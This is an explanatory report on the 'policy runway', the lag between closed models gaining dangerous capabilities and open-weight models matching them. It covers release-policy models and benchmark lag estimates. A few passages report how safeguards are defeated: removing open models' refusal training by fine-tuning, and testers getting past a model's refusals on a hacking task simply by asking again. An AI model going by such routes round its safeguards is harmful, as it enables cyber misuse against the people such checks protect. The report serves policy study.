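# Policy runway: how much time governments have to respond when open AI models gain new capabilities

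## What a policy runway is

A policy runway is the time between the first credible sign that AI can do something new and when anyone can download a model that does it. Governments care about it mainly for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a pathogen. These capabilities tend to appear first in a model that its developer runs on its own machines and can switch off. Some months later, another developer publishes a similarly capable model that anyone can download. Governments have those months to prepare, for example by getting software patched or stockpiling vaccines.

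### Open and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it answers a question. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, or open for short, and anyone can download, run and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the developer's own service. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, training data and code are freely available. The first four levels count as closed. They include services that let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further for their own purposes, because those customers never get the weights. "Open source" is a stricter label than "open-weight". Meta's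 Llama models, for example, are open-weight but not open source, because Meta has not published the training code and attaches restrictive licence terms.

Users can host open models privately, adapt them to a particular task, pay only for the computing, and rely on a model that no provider can alter or retire, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The last advantage is also the source of the trouble, because a model that can't be retired stays available to everyone. In all of AISI's cyber testing so far, closed models have held the frontier, which is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached at a given date.

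In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then, 404 Media reported, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Such sites can take copies down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users. It does not stop a determined person who finds a copy elsewhere or already has one.

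Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) in *The Next Mythos Moments*. Anthropic could obey the order and the government could reverse it, but no order of that kind could have recalled WizardLM 2.

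Publication also weakens the safeguards. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block requests, ban users and fix a weakness for everyone at once. With an open model, the developer can do little more than train it before release to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can undo that training. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counts about 7,000 open models whose safeguards people have deliberately removed, and warns that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to fine-tune the model at all. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, it occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

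*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that every check before release matters more because the developer cannot withdraw an open model afterwards. Governments cannot have it withdrawn either, so one that uses its runway badly must defend against the capability permanently.

### Where the runway starts and ends

People can reasonably disagree about what counts as the "first credible sign" in the definition. The earliest candidate is a forecast. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner measures the runway from when there is a clear forecast that a specific capability is coming. She judged that this point had already passed for models that help novices create known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

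The next point is an internal result, when the developer tests an unreleased model and finds the capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues for tying security policy to this point because a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern once it exists, whether or not it is for sale. The reasoning is sound, but a government can respond to an internal result only if someone reports it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a company that finds dangerous biological capabilities in its next model might hesitate to report them if no rule requires it to. If it stayed silent, officials would lose part of the runway without knowing that it had begun.

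The remaining candidates are both public events, the publication of a test result and the closed model's general release. Release dates are easy to look up, so they are the natural basis for measurement. AISI measured the time from the release of a closed model to the release of an open model that performed about as well, and got 4 to 7 months for hacking skills. The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months on its index of general capability for the period since January 2026. Figures like these are capability lags, which measure how much earlier a closed model reached the same score as a given open model. A capability lag equals the runway only if nobody had any warning before the closed model came out, and often somebody did. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026 and at first let only selected companies use it, so counting from general release leaves out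 the warning that the announcement gave.

The end of the runway is no clearer than its start. Open weights are released on a definite date, which the developer sometimes announces beforehand. In July 2026, for example, AISI was waiting to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due at the end of that month. But people who have a model may not be able to use it immediately. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, separates having a model from being able to use it, and lets the delay between the two differ by kind of user. Hardware is one cause of delay, because some open models need specialised machines, while others run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Toner reckons that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming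 chip only a couple of years later.

For hacking, the delay may already be close to zero, because few attackers would have to wait for prices to fall. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run of a simulated network attack cost $46 with the best open model it tested and about $85 with closed models of similar skill.

The runway could also end at the first serious misuse, which is what governments want to prevent, but that date is nearly useless for planning because nobody can know it in advance and attackers seldom announce themselves. It might even fall before any open release. Just Security reports that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Theft of the weights would be worse, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Governments would have no runway at all if somebody discovered a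 technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, a possibility Toner raises.

An invented timeline shows how much hangs on these choices. Suppose a credible forecast appears at month 0, the developer sees the capability in its own tests at month 2, an outside tester publishes a result at month 3 and the closed model goes on general release at month 4. An open model matches it at month 9. The first serious misuse comes at month 12, and by month 15 the open model runs on ordinary hardware. The runway, in months, is then:

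| Start | To open weights | To first serious misuse | To ordinary hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Internal result | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Published test | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| General release of closed model | 5 | 8 | 11 |

Two officials could agree on all of these dates and still quote runways of 5 and 15 months, because they chose different start and end points. For most purposes, the most useful end point is the release of open weights, since that is the last point at which anyone can decide to hold the model back. The start should be the earliest sign that a government would act on, which may come later than the first sign.

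### Adaptation buffers and fixed capabilities

All this assumes that one can say which capability the runway is for. Toner explains why that matters by contrasting the rising cost of training the world's best model with the steeply falling cost of reproducing any given level of performance once somebody has reached it. A policy can therefore target either the frontier or a fixed capability. A frontier target covers whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, and those remain few, expensive and fairly easy to find. A fixed-capability target is one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid, and each year more people can afford to reach it.

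Toner compares the problem to controlling nuclear weapons. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year, inspectors could begin by watching a handful of enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability likewise have to cover more and more people over time. She thinks export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the huge clusters that train frontier models.

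Misuse by terrorists or criminals is a fixed-capability problem because an attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack, even if a better one exists. In a footnote, Toner considers the objection that defenders will have the better model, so the gap between the two models may be what matters. She grants that using the better model this way can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of a wider defence. Defenders still have to act on what the model produces. If it writes a patch for a water company's software, for example, the company has to install it.

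Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Many of the preparations she has in mind don't involve AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. She thinks the buffer can be lengthened in two ways, with limited restrictions that delay a capability's wide availability and with better forecasting that helps people see it coming earlier. She does not extend the idea to the risk that AI systems themselves escape human control, where she is much less confident that adapting as we go would work.

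AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as "preparation time", in which cyber defenders who can use the best closed models act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. This time is only for defenders, and it starts once they have a model to use. Toner's buffer is broader because it is for society at large and can start with a forecast.

"Policy runway" is a convenient label more than an established term, and other writers have different names for nearly the same interval. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, writes of a window for defenders to prepare, and adds that the difficulty is deciding who counts as a defender. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say "lead time". Just Security uses "head start" for programmes that give chosen companies a powerful model early. Commey calls such an arrangement a defender-first window if a public release follows, and says it gives defenders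 an exclusive advantage only if they finish deploying their protection both before that release and before adversaries find a substitute. *The Closing Window* (2026) uses "window" for something else, the period in which governments can still act to preserve their ability to restrain AI development at all, which could end whether or not anyone publishes another open model.

### Runway minus response time

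A runway is long or short only in comparison with the time a government needs. That response time covers noticing the capability, assessing it, deciding what to do and putting the measure into effect. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, divides the work on open models into similar steps: collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, act. The difference between the two quantities is the slack:

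slack = runway − response time

In an invented case using the dates from the table, a closed model with a new hacking ability goes on general release, and an open model matches it 5 months later. The government needs 1 month to assess the ability, 3 to decide on a response and 6 to put defences in place, a total of 10 months. The slack is 5 − 10 = −5, so the defences are complete 5 months too late. If the government starts from the forecast, which came 4 months before the closed release, the runway becomes 9 months and the shortfall drops to 1, even though the open model arrives on the same date and officials work no faster. Starting that early requires officials to be willing to spend money on a prediction. A ministry that insists on waiting for the published test has a runway of 6 months and a shortfall of 4.

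The sum of 10 months assumes that each step waits for the one before. Commey notes that, when people obtain a model, the times for steps done in sequence add up, while steps done in parallel take as long as the slowest. The same applies to governments. If work on the defences begins as soon as the assessment is finished, while ministers are still deciding, the response takes 1 + 6 = 7 months. That is 2 months too long if the runway is counted from the closed release, but leaves 2 months to spare if it is counted from the forecast. Some measures cannot start early because they need a new law or a budget first. Other work can be finished before any runway begins. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI, the US government's centre for testing advanced AI, to build its evaluations for open models now, because nobody can produce standards and test procedures at the last minute.

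Defensive work can still help when slack is negative, because partial protection counts. Suppose the six months of defensive work in the original example protect one system after another at a steady rate. Assessment and decision take four months, so with a 5-month runway a sixth of the systems are safe when the open model arrives, and with a 9-month runway five-sixths are. A government that protects hospitals and power stations first would do better than those fractions suggest. For other defences, the fractions overstate the protection, since a vaccine, for example, protects nobody until it is fully developed.

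Whether a runway is long enough therefore depends on the danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks' lead time might have been enough for software companies to patch the flaws Mythos could find, while vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take far longer. Five months could be ample time to patch software but far too short for those other defenses. Runways can also overlap. Toner is pessimistic about our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years of each other. Her pessimism is justified, because the same officials would be assessing all the threats at once and each response would take longer.

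## Formal models of delay: who is held back and what the time is worth

### Why there is a warning period at all

The falling cost of reproducing a given level of AI performance, which Toner stresses, comes from better chips and better methods for using them. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to 93% accuracy on a standard image-recognition test, and by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of how this spreads capabilities around. A developer spends an amount i on computing, and the hardware and algorithms of the day, f_t, turn that money into performance p:

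p = f_t(i)

As f_t improves, a fixed level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the paper's "access effect"), and a fixed budget buys more performance (the "performance effect"). Suppose some dangerous ability appears once p passes a certain level. The biggest spenders reach that level first, then companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. By the time the companies with moderate budgets reach it, the biggest spenders have usually moved beyond it.

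The performance effect explains why the same few developers tend to be the first to reach each new dangerous capability, and the access effect explains why others soon reach it too. Pilz and colleagues call the time in between a "critical period", which is roughly the policy runway. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) borrows the idea but measures the period from when developers tell governments what they have found. In April 2025 the American and British testing institutes had no means of tracking models that developers used only in-house.

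Leaders can lose their advantage if performance hits a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so there is little left to gain and others have caught up. Under a ceiling, defenders would lose the advantage of a better model, though a dangerous capability would not reach the public any sooner. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a better model might not help defenders in biology, because a cure can be harder to find than a toxin.

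Falling training costs alone do not seem to explain how short the runway is. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes a projection that the cost of reaching a given capability will fall about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would catch up in 20 months, and one with half the budget would catch up in 6 months. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking. Either the makers of open models spend nearly as much as the leaders, or they have other ways of catching up, such as distillation.

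Most people who gain the capability will never train a model, because somebody will publish one. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic model of the decision to publish, predicts that a firm with a large quality lead over the open alternatives will tend to keep its model closed. The runway is therefore likely to end when a developer some way behind the leader publishes its weights, long before an individual could afford to train a comparable model.

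### Three groups and four release policies

A queue ordered by budget would put most criminals near the back. Commey models what happens when some of the most dangerous users can jump it. The model has three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries (S), such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release.
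- Opportunistic adversaries (O) use whatever is easy to get.
- Defenders (D) are the many separate software maintainers and organisations that would use the model for protection.

A developer already has a model useful for both attack and defence, and must choose one of four release policies. Under controlled access (C), the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. Under a defender-first window, P(τ), selected defenders get the model immediately and the public gets the weights after a time τ. The other two policies publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards (O_G) or with minimal restrictions (O_0).

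Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait for an adequate substitute. Commey draws their waiting times, T_S and T_D, from exponential distributions with rates λ_S and λ_D, so a group's average wait is 1/λ, and its chance of finding a substitute in the next week is the same however long it has already waited. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. These rates, like the model's other inputs, are illustrative assumptions.

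The value of a release policy r to society is

W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r

Here b_r is the flow of ordinary benefits, including privacy, competition and local control, and H_r is the expected harm at each moment. The discount rate ρ, 0.35 a year in the baseline, makes later years count for less. I_r is a one-off expected loss, mainly from being unable to recall published weights. Harm depends on how far attackers are ahead of defenders:

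Δ_r(t) = Δ₀ + q_S X_S(t) − (q_D + ηn_r) X_D(t)

Each X is 0 until the group has the capability and 1 afterwards. The q terms measure how much the model helps each side, n_r is how widely it reaches defenders, and η is how much protection comes from many defenders taking part. A large gap does disproportionately more damage than a small one. Misuse by opportunists is a separate term in H_r, a steady flow m_r that is much larger under open release.

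### What restriction does to each group

Proposition 1 compares how long sophisticated adversaries and defenders have the capability while the developer restricts its model. A group that gets a substitute at time T has it from then on, which is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ in discounted years. Averaging over all possible values of T gives

A_i = λ_i / [ρ(λ_i + ρ)]

This rises with λ_i, so A_S exceeds A_D exactly when λ_S exceeds λ_D. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, they have the capability for longer than defenders under restriction. With the baseline rates, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, out of a possible 2.86.

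Open release gives the model to everyone, and each group gains the time it would otherwise have spent waiting, 1/(λ_i + ρ). Defenders gain 0.95 discounted years and sophisticated adversaries 0.77, a difference in the direction advocates of openness would expect. But the least capable attackers, opportunists who would never have found a substitute, gain the most, at 2.86. Whether release is worthwhile depends on how much damage the opportunists do, how much protection the defenders manage to build and how much it matters that nobody can take the weights back.

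Proposition 2 makes the comparison at a single date, t years ahead. Immediate release adds this much expected capability to group i:

ΔC_i(t) = q_i e^(−λ_i t)

The exponential is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. At one year it is 39% for sophisticated adversaries and 50% for defenders, so if the model is equally useful to both, release helps defenders more. In general, defenders gain more only if q_D/q_S is greater than e^(−(λ_S − λ_D)t). In an example from Commey, the adversary finds a substitute four times as fast as the defender, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defense, so release adds 0.68 units of capability to the adversary and 0.61 to the defender.

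Proposition 3 asks when open release overtakes control. For this, Commey assumes that harm rises in a straight line with capability. Let Ψ(λ_S) be the welfare of an open policy minus the welfare of control. Ψ always increases with λ_S, since control prevents less harm when adversaries have other ways to get the capability. If it starts below zero and ends above it, it crosses once, at

λ_S* = ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ = −ρΨ(0)/(αq_S)

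and α converts adversary capability into harm. θ is easier to grasp in words. Take the cost of choosing release in a world where sophisticated adversaries would never find a substitute, and divide it by the harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. If θ is 0.5, release becomes the better choice once their average wait is under three years. If θ is 0.8, the wait has to be under about nine months. If θ is 1 or more, control is better even when these adversaries already have a substitute, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are too large. The answer for a real model could fall in any of these ranges, and nobody has estimated θ for one.

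Proposition 4 deals with the argument that open models are safer because so many people can use them to find and fix problems. Raising η, the productivity of this shared effort, favours release whenever

(1 − f)n_open > [λ_D/(λ_D + ρ)] n_C

where f is the nuisance that safeguards cause for honest users. With the baseline numbers the left side is 0.87 and the right side 0.12, so the condition holds easily. A higher η then lowers the threshold in Proposition 3. The proposition does not establish that η is large in practice, and extra users add protection only if they deploy something.

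### What a defender-first window buys

A defender-first window seems to offer a way out of this trade-off, but only if defenders finish deploying their protection in time. Commey gives this deployment a random time T_P with rate μ. Proposition 5 gives the probability that it comes before both the adversary's substitute and the public release:

Pr(T_P < min{T_S, τ}) = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ_S)τ))

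The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish before the adversary if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

This example uses λ_S = 0.95 from the paper and μ = 2 a year, a value chosen here for illustration, so deployment takes six months on average. A 4-month window then succeeds about 42% of the time and a 10-month window about 62%. The table also covers slower and faster defenders.

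| Average time to deploy | 4-month window | 10-month window | Window that never closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (μ = 1) | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 42% | 62% | 68% |
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5, the paper's baseline) | 50% | 68% | 72% |
| 3 months (μ = 4) | 65% | 80% | 81% |

For the six-month defenders, the 4-month window runs out before anyone has finished in 37% of cases, and the adversary gets a substitute first in another 20%. The 10-month window runs out in only 9% of cases, and the main cause of failure is instead the adversary getting a substitute first, which happens in 29%. Extra months therefore help a lot at first and then hardly at all. Doubling the speed of deployment raises the success rate of the 4-month window from 42% to 65%, slightly more than adding six months would.

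When adversaries are quick and defenders slow, even a long window achieves little. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. A one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and an endless one would raise that only to 11.1%. If a head start were the only benefit of delay and delay had any downside, the best window would shrink towards zero as λ_S grew.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model and takes a more favourable view of such windows. In its game, a developer chooses how long to give defenders exclusive use of a new AI model, and then a defender and an attacker race over a few software flaws. The defender has to find each flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and write an exploit. Better AI models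 speed up both sides, but the attacker still tends to finish first because it has fewer steps. When both sides switch at the same time from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender is hardly better off.

In the main case, giving Mythos to defenders first cut the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 with the best window, which was 24 weekly rounds (168 days). Early release to defenders beat both immediate publication and keeping the model from everyone in 80% to 95% of random draws, depending on the pair of models compared.

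The case for having that window is much stronger than the estimate of its length. The estimate falls from 24 weeks to 12 if the race is over one flaw instead of two. The success rates for each step came from GPT-5.1 playing a panel of five security experts, and the cost of delay was an assumed value. Attackers in this game also cannot get the new model, or anything like it, until the developer releases it. But at Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated adversary would have about a 35% chance of getting a substitute within the 24 weeks.

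### Which policy comes out best

With all baseline inputs, Commey finds that a defender-first window of 1.72 years is the best policy, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Controlled access comes third and minimally restricted weights last. The window is nearly four times as long as the one in *The Oracle's Gambit* and close to the two-year maximum the simulation allows, so Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation.

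The more informative exercise varies thirteen inputs at once, including the substitution rates, opportunistic misuse, deployment speed and the benefits of openness. Commey solved the model at 2,048 evenly spread combinations, and did this three times with narrow, medium and wide ranges for the inputs, each set of ranges containing the last. Every policy was best somewhere in all three. In the medium design, the winners were:

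| Policy | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

These figures are the share of points at which each policy comes out best, not the probability that it is right. The author chose the range of points, and changing that range changes the shares. Controlled access comes out best at 7.7% of points in the narrow design and 32.3% in the wide one, where it almost ties with safeguarded weights.

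In the model, controlled access wins 2.5% of the time when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and 38.2% when it is in the highest. The speed of adversary substitution has a smaller effect, with controlled access's share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. Raising the assumed benefits of openness cuts that share from 31.5% to 6.5%. The number of amateurs who would misuse the capability and the good an open model does for everyone else therefore matter at least as much in this model as whether China or another rival would get the capability anyway, which is often the focus of the debate about release.

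Default safeguards can also be worth having if they deter enough casual misuse to outweigh the nuisance to honest users. This holds even though people can easily remove them, and Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries always do.

### How far the assumptions hold

The weakest assumption in the window calculation is that the rates are constant. An exponential deployment time gives defenders a good chance of finishing in the first few weeks, which is hard to believe for a hospital that has to test and install patches across its systems. For short runways, the shape of the distribution matters more than the average. If deployment always takes exactly six months, the same average as before, defenders still finish within the 10-month window 62% of the time, but they never finish within the 4-month window.

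The same problem affects the adversary's side. An open model of similar ability is unlikely to appear in the first month and quite likely to appear by the seventh, so the risk should rise over time. If that model is certain to arrive in month 7, the first months of the window are safer than the formula implies, and extending the window past month 7 is useless.

Commey also assumes that the groups get their substitutes independently, whereas a new open model reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. The first four propositions still hold, because they use only each group's own average. The window formula is more sensitive to the assumption, because what defenders do can affect when attackers are ready. A skilled attacker can learn from a patch where the flaw was. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos, cites earlier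 research finding that attacks become more frequent in the short run after a disclosure or a patch. Commey's model also leaves out the increased chance of a leak when an early-access programme adds recipients.

The formal model treats access as all or nothing, but real substitutes can be partial. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three other AI models could find six software flaws linked to Mythos when directed to the files containing them. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2, an open model, found none. An attacker with GPT-5.5 would have had a substitute for some purposes but not others. Six flaws are a very small sample, though, and the researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from the models rather than the effort spent searching.

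The largest difficulty is that nobody has measured the rates. Commey lists six missing quantities, including how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers would gain the capability only through public release. Some related evidence comes from *SoK*, a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, in which Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. That would put μ at no more than about 4.6 for installation alone, not counting the time to find the flaw and write the patch. The review also found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026 while the time from report to fix barely changed, so better models have not yet made defenders noticeably faster.

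The baseline λ_S looks too low for hacking. A sophisticated adversary with no better option can still wait for the next open model, and AISI puts that lag at 4 to 7 months, well below the assumed 13. If the average wait were 5.5 months, the chance of success with μ = 2 would drop from 42% to 36% for the 4-month window and from 62% to 46% for the 10-month window. Commey excludes AISI's figures from the calibration, arguing that equal test scores do not make a model an adequate substitute in a real attack. This caution is fair, but it also applies to defenders' substitutes.

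### The older problem of disclosing software flaws

Security researchers have faced a version of this choice for decades. When they find a flaw in a program, they usually tell the vendor privately and allow some time for a patch before the details become public. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long the vendor should get. In the model, a deadline long enough for the vendor to produce a patch and short enough to make it hurry is better than immediate publication or permanent secrecy. The industry settled on 90 days as the norm.

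The defender-first window works the same way, except that the risk is an adversary getting a substitute model rather than an outsider finding the same flaw. Secrecy used to be fairly safe because rediscovery was rare. By one estimate that Lbath and colleagues quote, others find only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year, which implies about 1.4% during a 90-day embargo. At Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated adversary has a 21% chance of getting a substitute model within 90 days. AI may also be making flaws easier to rediscover. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019), disclosure can be the best policy only when hackers can search for unknown flaws at low cost. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI is driving that cost towards zero, so attackers will find the flaw whether or not anyone announces it.

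In the older model, vendors choose when to patch, and the deadline influences their choice. Commey's model leaves this out and keeps μ the same however long the window is, so in Proposition 5 a longer window can never reduce the chance of success. In practice, a longer window might tempt defenders to put the work off. If extending the window from 4 months to 10 made them take twice as long, μ would fall from 2 to 1 and the chance of success would fall from 42% to 41%.

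## How far open models trail on general benchmarks

Commey had to guess how long adversaries wait for a substitute model, but several groups measure something close to it. They track how long open models take to match closed ones on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and ten months. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the models themselves, and partly because they use "the lag" to mean different quantities.

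### How to compute a lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka measured how far major open releases since May 2024 trailed closed models. For each open model, he found the first closed model that scored at least as high and subtracted its release date from the open model's. The scores came from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale.

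On that index, the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1, 2026. Kimi's weights came out on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open model had scored higher.

A lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops, so lags are lowest on release day. If Kimi K3.1 Pro kept its lead among open models for 90 days, for example, its lag would grow from 64 days to 154 and average 109. The gap between the same two models could therefore be reported as either 64 or 109 days.

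The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was much further behind. It scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo's weights came out on December 1. This gap matters for competition between the two countries but doesn't affect the runway, which ends when someone in any country publishes a good enough model.

A government worried about one particular capability needs a slightly different figure. Suppose the capability appears at a score of s. Then the lag for that level is

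L(s) = (date the first open model reaches s) − (date the first closed model reached s)

Raschka's release-day lag is L(s) at the new model's own score, which is the highest level the model reaches and so the one closed models reached most recently. For any lower level that no open model had reached before, the wait was at least as long. For example, Claude Fable 5 reached 323 on June 9. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach that score, the wait was 148 days, more than twice Kimi's quoted lag.

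The two versions can differ by more than a year. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. TIME reported that November that Epoch AI put the same model's lag at about 16 months, because Epoch measured how long an open model had taken to match the first version of GPT-4. Both figures can be right, because Llama went well past GPT-4, to a level that closed models had reached only in May 2024. An official who started preparing when GPT-4 appeared had about 16 months before anyone could download a model as capable.

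Neither version can measure the lag on a capability until an open model matches it, so all the published figures describe gaps that have already closed. On December 3 the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and how far open models lag behind it will be unknown until one reaches that score. If the latest closed models are unusually hard to copy, the lag figures will be slow to reflect it.

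### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI's November 2024 report covered hundreds of models released since 2018 and estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. The lag ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the benchmark, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open models. Epoch's researchers described the lag as something similar to a policy runway, a window in which policymakers and AI companies could assess new capabilities before those capabilities reached open models.

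In October 2025 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each score that both open and closed models had reached, Epoch measured how much later the open model got there. The average lag for January 2023 to October 2025 was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

Much of the apparent drop in the lag, from a year to a quarter of a year, must come from the change of method, because the new average included 2023 and 2024, the years in which the older report had found the longer lag. Epoch now counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Under that rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126. Llama 3.1 405B, released a couple of months later, scored 128, which counted as a tie with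 the 130 scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leading closed model. The measured gap therefore fell from more than a year to zero within one summer.

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate used the same index but averaged the lag over days. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. To test for significance, Epoch refitted the index to many random resamples of the benchmark scores and treated the two models as level if the open one came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

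This rule is generous, since an open model can lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months. The rule makes such a difference because the scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158, which is within that range.

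The six-month figure is probably the better guide to early 2026. Epoch also found that open models trailed by an average of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The rise in Epoch's ECI estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew, because Epoch changed the averaging and the earlier confidence interval already included four.

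Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared open and closed models by the length of task they can complete. It used results from the research group METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a human and estimates the length at which each model succeeds in half its attempts. Mozilla fitted curves to these results and found that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). At the time of Mozilla's report, which used data up to September 1, closed models could handle tasks that take an expert 8 to 12 hours. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, though its figure is close to Epoch's.

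Mozilla also calculated that the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about a year. A similar extrapolation has already failed. In June 2026 the AI company Doubleword, partly in jest, extended a trend line in *Prediction* (2026) and projected that the lag would reach zero around December 3, 2026. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Doubleword had warned that its trend line came from a single benchmark.

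Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using a single scale for the whole period, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests, and measure how long open models took to catch the closed model that began the era. The second era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering. Open models took 8.5 months to catch it. In the third, the era of agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

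The paper concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era. But three eras allow only two comparisons, and one of those is a drop from 8.5 months to 6, which is well short of half. Of these studies, the paper still comes closest to measuring policy runway, because it tracks the time from when a new kind of ability first appears to when an open model has it.

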